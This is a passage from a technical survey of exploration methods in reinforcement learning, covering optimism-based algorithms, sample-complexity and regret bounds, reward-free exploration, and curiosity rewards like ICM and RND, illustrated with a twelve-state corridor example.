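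With 20 visits per pair, the typical error in the estimated chance of red is 0.11. This error does no harm here because the route to room 10 is the same from both start states. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires a much higher threshold of at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\epsilon)^3$ visits per pair, where $N$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the maximum reward, $\epsilon$ the permitted loss in average reward, and $T$ the time the optimal policy needs to bring its average reward within $\epsilon$ of its long-run level. For the corridor with $\epsilon=0.1$, $T$ is about 100 and the threshold is about 110 trillion. Anyone who runs R-max uses a smaller threshold and loses the proof's guarantee.

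### Why optimism pays off or teaches the agent something

An R-max agent follows one plan and never decides whether to explore or exploit. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that over $T$ steps the agent either earns close to the optimal reward or has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state-action pair.

The proof compares the model with reality. The model replaces unknown outcomes only with better ones, so the plan's value in the model is at least the true optimal value. Apart from small errors in the known rows, the model also matches reality on every path that avoids unknown pairs. The plan's real value therefore falls short of its predicted value by at most $R_{\max}$ times the probability of reaching an unknown pair. If that probability is below $\alpha/R_{\max}$, the agent earns within $\alpha$ of the optimum. Otherwise, the agent will soon reach an unknown pair and learn from it.

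In the corridor, the agent can behave optimally while knowing only one of the 24 pairs. Suppose it breaks ties in favour of Forward instead. It walks straight to room 10, takes Forward there 20 times, and marks that pair as known after 30 steps. The pair's value is now 10, which is as much as any unknown pair could be worth, so the agent stays and collects the reward for ever.

Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for games in which an opponent also moves, which is why they wanted a single plan. An opponent may be able to keep the agent away from everything unknown, which would defeat an agent committed to exploring. An R-max agent loses nothing in that case, because the opponent can only block it by keeping it in known states, where its predictions are correct.

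### Counting the steps on which the agent does badly

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, measure learning by sample complexity. This is the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worth more than $\epsilon$ less than the best policy from the same state. For R-max with a suitable threshold, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample complexity is at most of the order of

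$$\frac{S^2A}{\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

up to logarithmic factors, one of which contains $\delta$. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. For the corridor with $\epsilon=0.1$ the expression is about 290 billion. Its use is in showing how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, since random actions can need a number of steps exponential in $S$.

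The factor $S^2A$ is the number of transition probabilities in the table. Delayed Q-learning, which learns action values without keeping a model, has a bound proportional to $SA$, but with $\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8$ in the denominator. Strehl and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $(SA/\epsilon^2)\ln(S/\delta)$ in the worst case, which left a wide gap between this lower bound and the upper bound for R-max. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

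Sample complexity is lenient in that it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent that has entered a poor region it cannot leave still scores well as long as it does its best there. The measure also sets no limit on when the bad steps occur, because an agent may take a very long time to reach some part of the environment and must then make its mistakes there.

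The bound doesn't include the computation needed for planning. In the R-max model, a state's best value stays at the maximum until the agent knows every action there, so Strehl and colleagues let the agent postpone planning until then. In the corridor, this halves the number of replans from 24 to 12. Strehl, Li and Littman (2006) had already gone further with real-time dynamic programming, which updates values only for the states the agent passes through. This was much faster and weakened the bounds only slightly.

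### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

R-max has a sharp edge. A pair with 19 visits counts as completely unknown and a pair with 20 as settled. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a smoother rule called MBIE-EB, where EB stands for exploration bonus. The agent uses the observed frequencies from the first visit onwards and adds a bonus to each pair:

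$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the optimistic value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat r$ is the average observed reward, $\hat P$ is the observed transition frequency, and $n$ is the visit count. An unvisited state-action pair receives the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent solves the equation by ordinary value iteration.

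The square root reflects how averages behave, since the error in an average of $n$ independent samples shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Strehl and Littman set

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAm/\delta)}{2}}$$

where $m$ is the largest number of visits the agent uses for any pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$ the bonus then covers the sampling error for every pair throughout the run, and $\tilde Q$ never falls below the true optimal value. The resulting bound on sample complexity has the same order as the one for R-max.

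In practice, an agent with a bonus can try bad actions fewer times than an R-max agent, an advantage the bounds do not reflect. R-max tries every action $m$ times, however bad the early results, while the bonus rule lets an agent drop an action as soon as its estimate plus bonus falls below the value of a better one. Strehl and Littman point out that this makes MBIE, a close relative of MBIE-EB, provably more efficient than R-max on some single-state problems.

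The theoretical value of $\beta$ is again very cautious. In the corridor with $\delta=0.05$ and $m=1{,}000$ it is about 26, so the bonus for a pair exceeds the largest possible one-step reward until the agent has visited the pair about 690 times. Rao and Whiteson object that MBIE needs careful tuning. They also find that R-max performs poorly in practice, because it chooses randomly among a state's unknown actions until it has learned them.

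### Plausible models and regret in UCRL2

In MBIE, the agent keeps a set of plausible models instead of adding a bonus. The set contains every model whose rows of transition probabilities lie within a certain L1 distance of the observed frequencies, and the agent plans with the most favourable one. This model is easy to find one row at a time. If the permitted distance is $d$, the agent adds probability $d/2$ to the most valuable next state and removes the same amount from the least valuable ones.

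This kind of optimism also gives probability to transitions that never happen. With $d=0.4$, the most favourable model of the corridor would give Back a 20% chance of leading straight to room 10. An agent that does not know which next states are possible must use some of its visits to rule this out.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of set in UCRL2, an algorithm for a single continuous run without discounting. UCRL2 divides the run into episodes, each with a fixed policy, and does not reset the environment between them. At the start of an episode, the agent computes the best policy for the most favourable plausible model. It follows that policy until the visit count of some state-action pair has doubled since the episode began. Under this rule, an agent in the corridor would replan at most about 500 times in a million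 steps.

Their measure is regret, the reward the agent has missed by not behaving optimally from the start. If $\rho^*$ is the highest achievable average reward per step and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is $T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$. For UCRL2, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret}\le 34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

$D$ is the diameter, the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. In the corridor it is 10. The diameter must be finite, so every state must be reachable from every other.

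The bound grows as $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per step tends to zero. This is a stronger requirement than low sample complexity, because an agent that always stays slightly less than $\epsilon$ below the optimum has a sample complexity of zero but regret that grows linearly with time. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that the guarantees for E3 and R-max translate into regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best.

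The UCRL2 bound is no more useful than the others for predicting regret on a small problem. An agent in the corridor can lose at most one unit of reward per step, and with $\delta=0.05$ the bound only falls below that trivial limit after about 780 million steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there are environments where the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) comes closer to this lower bound, with an upper bound of order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair. In the corridor $\Gamma$ is 2, so the factor $DS=120$ becomes $\sqrt{D\Gamma S}$, or about 15.

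### Drawing one model and acting on it

In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the agent draws one complete transition model from its posterior at the start of each episode, for example by drawing every row from its Dirichlet distribution. It computes the best policy for that model, follows it for the whole episode, and updates its counts. Rows with few visits vary widely between draws, so a draw sometimes makes an unfamiliar route look attractive and the agent tries it. PSRL therefore needs neither a bonus nor a set of plausible models to explore. As the counts grow, the draws become more alike and the agent explores less, without any schedule.

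The agent has to keep each draw for a whole episode. Suppose an agent in the corridor considers two models equally likely. In one, the corridor is as described. In the other, the door out of room 9 is locked, and the best policy is to keep pressing Back at the start for a small reward. With one draw per episode, the agent walks to the door in half of its episodes. If it made a new draw at every step, it would choose Forward and Back with equal probability, like the random agent that takes 2,046 steps on average to reach room 10.

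Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved in 2013 that the expected regret of PSRL over $T$ steps, divided into episodes of $H$ steps, is at most of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This resembles the bound for UCRL2, with $H$ in place of the diameter, but the expectation also averages over environments drawn from the agent's prior, so it gives no guarantee for a particular environment that the prior makes very unlikely. UCRL2 doesn't need a prior, but as a result it treats far-fetched models as plausible.

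### Pseudo-counts and their successors

Counts are useless to an agent that never sees the same state twice. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues proposed to infer a count from a model that predicts observations. Suppose that such a model gives an image a probability $p$ before the agent sees it and $p'$ after training on it once. If these were observed frequencies, they would equal $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$ for some count $N$ and total $n$. Solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count

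$$N=\frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

An image whose probability rises from 1% to 2% has a pseudo-count of about 1, and one whose probability rises from 1% to 1.01% has a pseudo-count of about 99. The agent receives a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the pseudo-count, as in MBIE-EB. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) check the idea on a predictor that adds one to the count of each possible observation, and find that its pseudo-count is exactly the real count plus one. With images, the bonus depends on how the predictor generalises, because a new image that it treats as familiar earns almost no bonus.

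Exploration depends on how well the agent can predict what its actions do, but a pseudo-count measures only how familiar an observation is. Later methods therefore tend to compute the exploration bonus from the transition model itself. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) revived the separate phases of E3, using a set of models that all fit the data. The agent first explores by seeking states where the models' predictions differ, then exploits.

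*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) learns in a single phase. Searching a set of plausible neural models for the most favourable one, or drawing a whole function from a posterior, usually takes too much computation. The agent instead plans with the average prediction and adds a multiple of the epistemic uncertainty to the reward. This directly extends the count bonus, because after $n$ observations of the same input, a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 and noise variance $v$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{v/(n+v)}$, which falls approximately as $1/\sqrt n$ once $n$ is much larger than $v$. The method has a regret guarantee for Gaussian processes and also works with image inputs. A radio-controlled car used it to learn a parking manoeuvre in 20 real attempts.

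### What is left when there is no task reward

E3 works unchanged without a task reward because its exploration plan never used one. R-max also still works, but with no reward in room 10 to settle for, the agent can't stop exploring early and takes all 1,360 steps in the corridor however it breaks ties. Once it knows every state-action pair, all policies have a value of zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action to another. A PSRL agent has this problem from the first step, since every policy has a value of zero in every model it could draw, and it needs an intrinsic reward to explore.

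With MBIE-EB, the bonus becomes the whole reward, so the agent keeps seeking out the state-action pairs it has visited least. This covers the environment but ignores how much is left to learn about each pair. After ten visits each, Forward and Back in room 4 earn the same bonus, although the first visit showed everything about Forward and learning the lamp's odds under Back takes hundreds.

A count bonus on observations can draw an agent away from information. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose user can either ask once whether an alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits and colours running. The odds of the display are known in advance, so an agent learns nothing about the machine by watching it. But the display keeps producing varied observations, and an agent that maximises the pseudo-count bonus always chooses it when the horizon is at least 64 steps.

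Optimism can also help an agent learn how to reach particular states. *Autonomous exploration for navigating in non-stationary CMPs* (Gajane, Ortner and colleagues, 2019) builds on UcbExplore, a 2012 algorithm by Lim and Auer for environments with a reset action. The agent picks a state it has not yet learned to reach, computes an optimistic route to it, and tests the route over many attempts. It keeps the route if it arrives reliably in about $L$ steps. The total number of steps grows in proportion to $L^3$ and to the number of states the agent discovers.

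## Covering the whole environment before any task is given

An agent with an intrinsic reward can explore forever. If its tasks will arrive only later, it also needs to know when its data are good enough to stop. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) defined this problem precisely in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They did so because designers often revise a reward function after seeing how the agent behaves, and collecting new data for every version is wasteful.

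### Exploration first, rewards afterwards

Reward-free exploration has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs a number of episodes of $H$ steps each and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. Someone gives it a reward function $r$, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and it must compute a policy $\hat\pi_r$ from the recorded data alone. Values here are undiscounted sums over an episode, so they cannot exceed $H$. With $s_1$ as the initial state, the requirement is

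$$\Pr\Big(\text{for every } r:\; V^*(s_1;r)-V^{\hat\pi_r}(s_1;r)\le\epsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Because "for every $r$" is inside the probability, the same dataset must work for all reward functions at once, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing the data.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues first learns how to reach each state. For each state $s$ and step $h$, the agent sets itself an artificial reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is the one most likely to reach $s$ at that step. The agent searches for this policy with EULER, an existing optimistic algorithm for learning with a given reward, and keeps all the policies that EULER tries. In $s$, it replaces the action these policies would take with a random one, so that every action gets some data. It then pools the policies for all states and steps, draws one at random for each new episode,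 and estimates the transition probabilities by counting the transitions in these episodes.

Let $P_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the chance that a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ the same chance for the random mixture. Jin and colleagues prove that

$$P_h^\pi(s,a)\le 2SAH\,\mu_h(s,a)$$

for every policy and every state that is not too hard to reach, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The 2 appears because the policies aimed at a state reach it at least half as often as the best policy does. The $A$ comes from the random action, and the $SH$ from the fact that only one new episode in $SH$ uses a policy aimed at that state and step. No later policy can then rely heavily on a place where the agent has little data.

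If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, the agent may never collect enough data there, but errors there hardly change the value of any policy. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore a state at step $h$ if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. A wrong transition can change later reward by at most $H$, and there are $SH$ combinations of state and step, so the ignored ones add at most $SH\times H\times\epsilon/(2SH^2)=\epsilon/2$ to the error in a policy's value.

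Room 10 is an extreme case in the corridor. In a ten-step episode, ten Forward moves bring the agent there just as the episode ends, so it never acts in that room. It cannot learn what either action does there, but no reward for those actions can count either, so only 22 of the 24 rows matter.

### Exploring to reduce a bound on the error

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced the separate searches for each state with a single rule, which they adapted from a 1994 algorithm by Fiechter. In their algorithm, RF-UCRL, the agent computes an upper bound on how wrong its model's values can be, for any policy and any reward function. Without discounting, the bound for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is

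$$E_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h,\;(H-h)\sqrt{\tfrac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}}+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}E_{h+1}(s',a')\Big\}$$

with $E_{H+1}=0$. The square root bounds the L1 error of the row after $n_h(s,a)$ visits at that step, and $H-h$ is the most reward that a wrong transition can still affect. The sum adds the errors that may follow, assuming the worst action each time. The factor $\beta$ grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ and with $S$ times the logarithm of the visit count.

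This formula contains no reward, so the agent can compute the bound from its counts alone. At every step, it takes the action with the largest bound, which leads it to collect data where the contribution to the error is greatest. It stops when the largest bound in the initial state is at most $\epsilon/2$, since the value of a policy planned in the model can fall below the optimal value by up to twice the model's value error.

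Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states. The agent started in the middle, had 20 steps per episode, and moved in the wrong direction one time in ten. An agent acting at random never reached the ends. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and when the agent later received a reward for the right-hand end, its estimate of the optimal value was nearly as accurate as that of an agent with a generative model. An agent that saw the reward from the start did even better, because it concentrated on the right-hand side. For this test, Kaufmann and colleagues removed the cap of $H-h$, which improved performance in practice.

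### What the guarantee costs

Later work mostly reduced the dependence on the horizon $H$. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, saved a factor of $H$ with RF-Express, whose exploration bonus shrinks as $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that when transition probabilities may differ from step to step, no algorithm can improve on the order of RF-Express's bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

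The table gives the leading term of each upper bound, without constants and logarithms, and its value for the corridor with $H=10$ and an error of 1 out of a maximum return of 10.

| Method or setting | Episodes | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| R-max with no task reward | $S^2AH^{11}/\epsilon^3$ | 29 trillion |
| Algorithm of Jin and colleagues | $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ | 28.8 million |
| RF-UCRL | $S^2AH^4/\epsilon^2$ | 2.88 million |
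| RF-Express | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 288,000 |
| Best bound when transitions are the same at every step | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ | 28,800 |
| Best bound for one known reward, transitions varying by step | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 24,000 |

Learning for every reward takes a factor of $S$ more samples than learning for one. With a single known reward, the agent needs only the average value of what follows each action, and the sampling error of an average does not depend on how many next states are possible. When the reward is given only after exploration, the agent must accurately estimate the whole row of transition probabilities for each state and action.

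For example, suppose an action leads to 100 states with equal probability and the agent has tried it 100 times. If the reward was fixed beforehand to be 1 in 50 of those states and 0 in the rest, the model's estimate of the average reward is typically off by 0.05. But someone who sees the data first can set the reward to 1 only in the states that came up more than once, and the model then overestimates the average reward by about 0.37. Guarding against every such choice requires a small L1 error in the estimated transition probabilities, and the number of visits needed to achieve that grows in proportion to the number of states $S$.

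The lower bound of Jin and colleagues relies on the same difficulty. In their construction, an action leads to one of many states with almost equal probabilities, and an agent that must plan for every reward has to recover the small differences. They place copies of this problem at the ends of a branching tree, where data from one copy give no information about another, and choose rewards that can send the agent to any one of them. This gives $S^2A$, and having the final states give reward at every remaining step adds a factor of $H^2$. Ridel and Cohen obtain the last factor of $H$ by letting the probabilities change at each step and allowing the agent to wait before it enters the tree, so it must learn about many versions of each copy.

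The extra factor of $S$ disappears if the later tasks come from a limited list. In reward-agnostic exploration, the agent explores without seeing any reward, but the number of possible reward functions is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$, and nobody chooses them in response to the data. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that order $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are then enough, the same order as for one known reward. This holds only when $\epsilon$ is very small, because the full bound has a further term, $S^4A^4H^6/\epsilon$, which is about 330 billion for the corridor.

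Ridel and Cohen reduce this term to $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$, or 2.88 million. Their agent first makes a single exploratory run. During this run, it earns a reward of $1/(c+n)$ for a state-action pair it has visited $n$ times at a given step, where $c$ is a constant. It then collects fresh data with the average of the policies from that run. Once the task is known, it plans pessimistically, subtracting a penalty wherever it has little data.

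### How much the corridor really needs

The hardest environment with twelve states and two actions requires 288,000 episodes, or 2.88 million steps, but the corridor is much easier. Its transitions are the same at every step, which removes a factor of $H$, and once the agent has tried each Forward move, it can be wrong only about the lamp. The matching lower bound also does not apply here, because Ridel and Cohen prove it only for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.2 at this horizon.

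Even the lamp has little effect on the return, because both start states lead to the same places. Being in one instead of the other changes the best achievable return by at most about 1. If the estimated chance of red is off by $e$, each press of Back adds at most about $2e$ to the agent's loss. At most nine presses in an episode have consequences, so an error of about 0.05 is small enough. For 95% confidence in all rows together, the agent needs about 740 presses of Back in each start state, and fewer in distant rooms, where an episode has time for fewer presses. About 300 well-chosen episodes provide all these presses.

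An agent running RF-UCRL would not stop there, because it cannot tell that its environment is so easy. Suppose every episode starts with a red lamp. After $K$ episodes, the agent has visited each pair at most $K$ times at any given step, so its error bound for the walk down the corridor is at least $(9+8+\dots+1)\sqrt{2\beta/K}$. With $\delta=0.1$, this falls to the stopping level of 0.5 only after about 2.5 million episodes, thousands of times more than the model needs to be good enough.

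### Spreading visits evenly

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed a different aim, which is to visit all states as evenly as possible. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The agent maximises the entropy of this distribution:

$$H(d_\pi)=-\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s)$$

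The agent keeps a weighted list of policies and draws one at random at the start of each run. It estimates $d(s)$, how often this mixture visits each state $s$, and assigns each state a reward of roughly $-\log d(s)$, which is high where visits are rare. It then plans for that reward, adds the resulting policy to the list with a small weight, and repeats. The agent follows one policy for the whole run because averaging the action probabilities of two good policies may spread its visits less evenly than following either one.

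Even coverage of states does not guarantee an accurate model, as the corridor shows. In ten-step episodes the agent can act in eleven states. Suppose it walks Forward throughout ten of every eleven episodes and presses Back at the start throughout the other. On average it spends equal time in each state, so the entropy, counted over whole episodes without discounting, is at its maximum of $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. But it has never pressed Back in rooms 1 to 9, so nine rows of its table are empty. Suppose a later task gives a reward of 1 for each Forward move out of the start. An agent that knows what Back does in room 1 can collect 5 in ten steps, while one that never uses Back outside the start collects 1. Viteri and colleagues construct a three-state case in which every policy with maximum entropy provides no information about the only unknown transition.

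Counting state-action pairs instead of states fills the empty rows, but an even spread still gives a row with one certain outcome as many visits as the lamp. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) treat spreading visits evenly over pairs as a game. A forecaster predicts which pairs the agent will visit, and the agent gets a larger reward for visiting pairs the forecaster considered unlikely. They prove that an agent can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the maximum entropy in order $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small. Spreading visits evenly is therefore provably easier than reward-free exploration, which needs a number of episodes that grows with $S^2$.

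A small change to the objective makes it better suited to planning. Ridel and Cohen consider maximising $\sum\log\mu_h(s,a)$ over all pairs and steps that the agent can reach. This sum is minus infinity if the agent never visits one of them, so maximising it rules out the mixture that never presses Back in the rooms. At the optimum, the ratios $P_h^\pi(s,a)/\mu_h(s,a)$ for any policy $\pi$ add up to at most $SAH$. This coverage guarantee is like the one Jin and colleagues obtain from their mixture.

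With images, an agent cannot tabulate how often it visits each state. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, estimate entropy from distances instead, in a method they call APT (Active Pre-Training). An encoder turns each image into a short code. It learns to give two slightly altered copies of the same image similar codes and different images dissimilar ones. The agent takes a batch of past transitions and rewards each one according to how far the code $z$ of its next image lies from its $k$ nearest neighbours $z^{(j)}$ in the batch:

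$$r=\log\Big(1+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z-z^{(j)}\|^{m}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions of the code. The agent gets more reward for images in sparsely visited regions because their neighbours are distant. After a long period without task reward, the agent trains further on a particular task. It reached human-level scores on 12 Atari games this way. APT carries over an encoder, a policy and a value network to the task. It doesn't learn a transition model, so a user who wants one has to train it separately on the collected data.

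Estimating how often a policy visits each state usually requires many runs of that policy. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these runs by computing the policy's long-run state distribution from an eigenvector. In grid worlds without randomness, the resulting policies explored about as well as policies from methods that use runs.

### Larger state spaces and many agents at once

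Bounds that depend on $S$ are of no use when there are too many states to count, so theorists assume some structure that lets the agent learn about one state from data on others. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are a linear function of $d$ known features of the state and action. The agent in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) explores by using its own uncertainty, divided by $H$, as the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues quote a bound of order $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes for linear MDPs. This bound does not include the number of states, but it is poor for small tabular problems, where $d=SA$, and gives about 14 billion episodes for the corridor.

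In a low-rank MDP, the agent must also learn the features. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) describes the goal as a policy cover, a set of policies that together reach every part of the state space almost as well as possible. This is the same idea as the pooled policies of Jin and colleagues. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the linear bounds can give false confidence when a user applies them to arbitrary features from a deep network, because the true transitions may not be linear in those features. He suggests fitting value functions to data from random actions and checking whether their errors on held-out data grow with the horizon.

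Several agents can also explore copies of the same environment in parallel. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, asked how often such agents must share what they have found. Their algorithm has $H$ phases. Each phase uses the transitions already learned for earlier steps to send agents to the states where the next step's transitions are still unknown. The number of agents per phase is polynomial, of order $S^6H^6A/\epsilon^2$, but this is still six trillion for the corridor.

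With $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $\rho$ phases, where $\rho$ is smaller than $H$, some environments provably require at least on the order of $A^{H/\rho}/\rho$ agents. If there is only one phase, all agents must choose their policies before any of them has observed anything. With two actions and ten steps, the expression then equals 1,024, which is also the average number of random ten-step episodes needed to reach room 10.

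## Rewards for prediction error and learning progress

An agent with a transition model can compare each prediction with what happens next. The earliest curious agents used the size of the prediction error as their intrinsic reward, and many later ones do too. The method needs no table of states, so it works with images. The reward falls wherever the model has learned to predict what happens, but not where the environment is random, and much of the later work tries to fix this problem.

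### Squared error and surprisal

If the model outputs a single predicted state $f(s,a)$, the usual reward is the squared error $\|s'-f(s,a)\|^2$. If it outputs probabilities, the usual reward is the surprisal, the negative log-probability of what happened:

$$r=-\log_2\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

An outcome with probability 1 earns nothing, and one with probability 1/2 earns 1 bit. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that squared error corresponds to the surprisal of a Gaussian prediction with fixed variance. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the network predict the variance as well, so an error of a given size earns more where the model expected to be precise. Their training loop is typical:

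1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores every transition.
2. It computes the surprisal of the new transitions under the current model.
3. It scales these rewards to keep their average within a set limit, and adds them to any task reward.
4. It improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. It updates the model on a sample of stored transitions and returns to step 1.

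Rewarding prediction error works well when the environment has little randomness. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the signal that an episode had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by learning to stay alive. The agents still scored more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the version, but did worse than random play in a few. They tended to avoid dying, since death returned them to the beginning of the game, where the model already predicted well.

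### The noisy television

In the corridor, suppose the agent's model is a table of counts with one fictitious observation of each of the twelve states. The agent earns $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits, for an untried Forward move, 1 bit for the same move after ten tries, and 0.15 bits after a hundred. Pressing Back still earns 1 bit under a perfect model because the lamp is random. Once the agent has learned the moves, walking to room 10 takes ten steps and earns almost nothing, while pressing Back at the start earns 1 bit per step indefinitely, so an agent that maximises surprisal stays at the start.

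If the agent knew from the start that only two states can follow each action, it would have little reason to leave. An untried Forward move would earn 1 bit the first time and less each time after that.

This is the noisy-television problem, named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent cannot leave a screen of static. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show exactly where it comes from. For an agent with ideal Bayesian predictions, and with $\theta$ standing for the true transition probabilities,

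$$\mathbb{E}[\text{surprisal}]=I(s';\theta)+H(s'\mid\theta)$$

The first term, the information gain, shrinks as the agent learns, while the second, the aleatoric uncertainty, remains. Viteri and colleagues find that the agent remains attracted to known randomness even when it gives distant rewards almost full weight.

Burda and colleagues also built a literal version by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents that received both a curiosity reward and a reward for reaching the last room learned far more slowly with the television than without it, although some reached the goal consistently after long training. A weak model can cause the same problem even without randomness, because the agent cannot distinguish errors the model is unable to reduce from noise.

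Achiam and Sastry argue that attraction to noise may be harmless because it dominates only once the model is nearly complete, when the agent may already have found the task reward. This argument is reasonable for an agent with a task, but it is of little use when the agent explores to complete its model.

### Predicting features of the image

One response is to change what the agent has to predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). An encoder turns each image into a list of features $\phi(s)$. An inverse model receives the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. A forward model receives the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it. The reward is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor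 $\eta$:

$$r=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s')-\phi(s')\big\|^2$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two models' errors, with 80% of the weight on the inverse model. Leaves moving in a breeze do not help identify the agent's action, so the encoder can omit them, and their motion then adds nothing to the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a maze from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, with the goal 270 steps away. The same learning algorithm without curiosity never reached the goal, while ICM always did. ICM still succeeded when white noise covered 40% of the image, but a version that predicted pixels performed poorly.

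That noise did not depend on the agent's actions. Noise that the agent triggers is harder to remove. In the original corridor, the room numbers before and after a step reveal the action, so the encoder can ignore the lamp and Back earns no reward. If we add a third action, Wait, which changes nothing, then at the start of the corridor only a change of colour distinguishes Back from Wait. The encoder now has to represent the colour, and Back becomes rewarding again. The channel-changing action probably had this effect in the maze, where the television also slowed agents with ICM's features. Newer tests, such as those in *CIG* (2026), deliberately use noise that the agent can trigger.

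### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting transitions altogether. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has seen. The reward for an observation $x$ is the remaining error:

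$$r=\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$$

The error is large for unfamiliar observations and small for familiar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness in the environment cannot keep the error high for images that recur. The lamp has only two appearances, so the reward for both soon runs out.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent that differed from RND only in its prediction problem. It had to predict random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. This agent ended up walking back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. Its mean score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND, 2,497 for an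 agent with no exploration bonus and 4,753 for the average human.

RND found no positive reward in the game Pitfall!, and in Montezuma's Revenge it rarely saved keys for the doors at the end of the first level. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that RND depends on how the random network is initialised, and that its bonus disappears as the predictor generalises. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the predictor's target from a normal distribution instead, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus declines.

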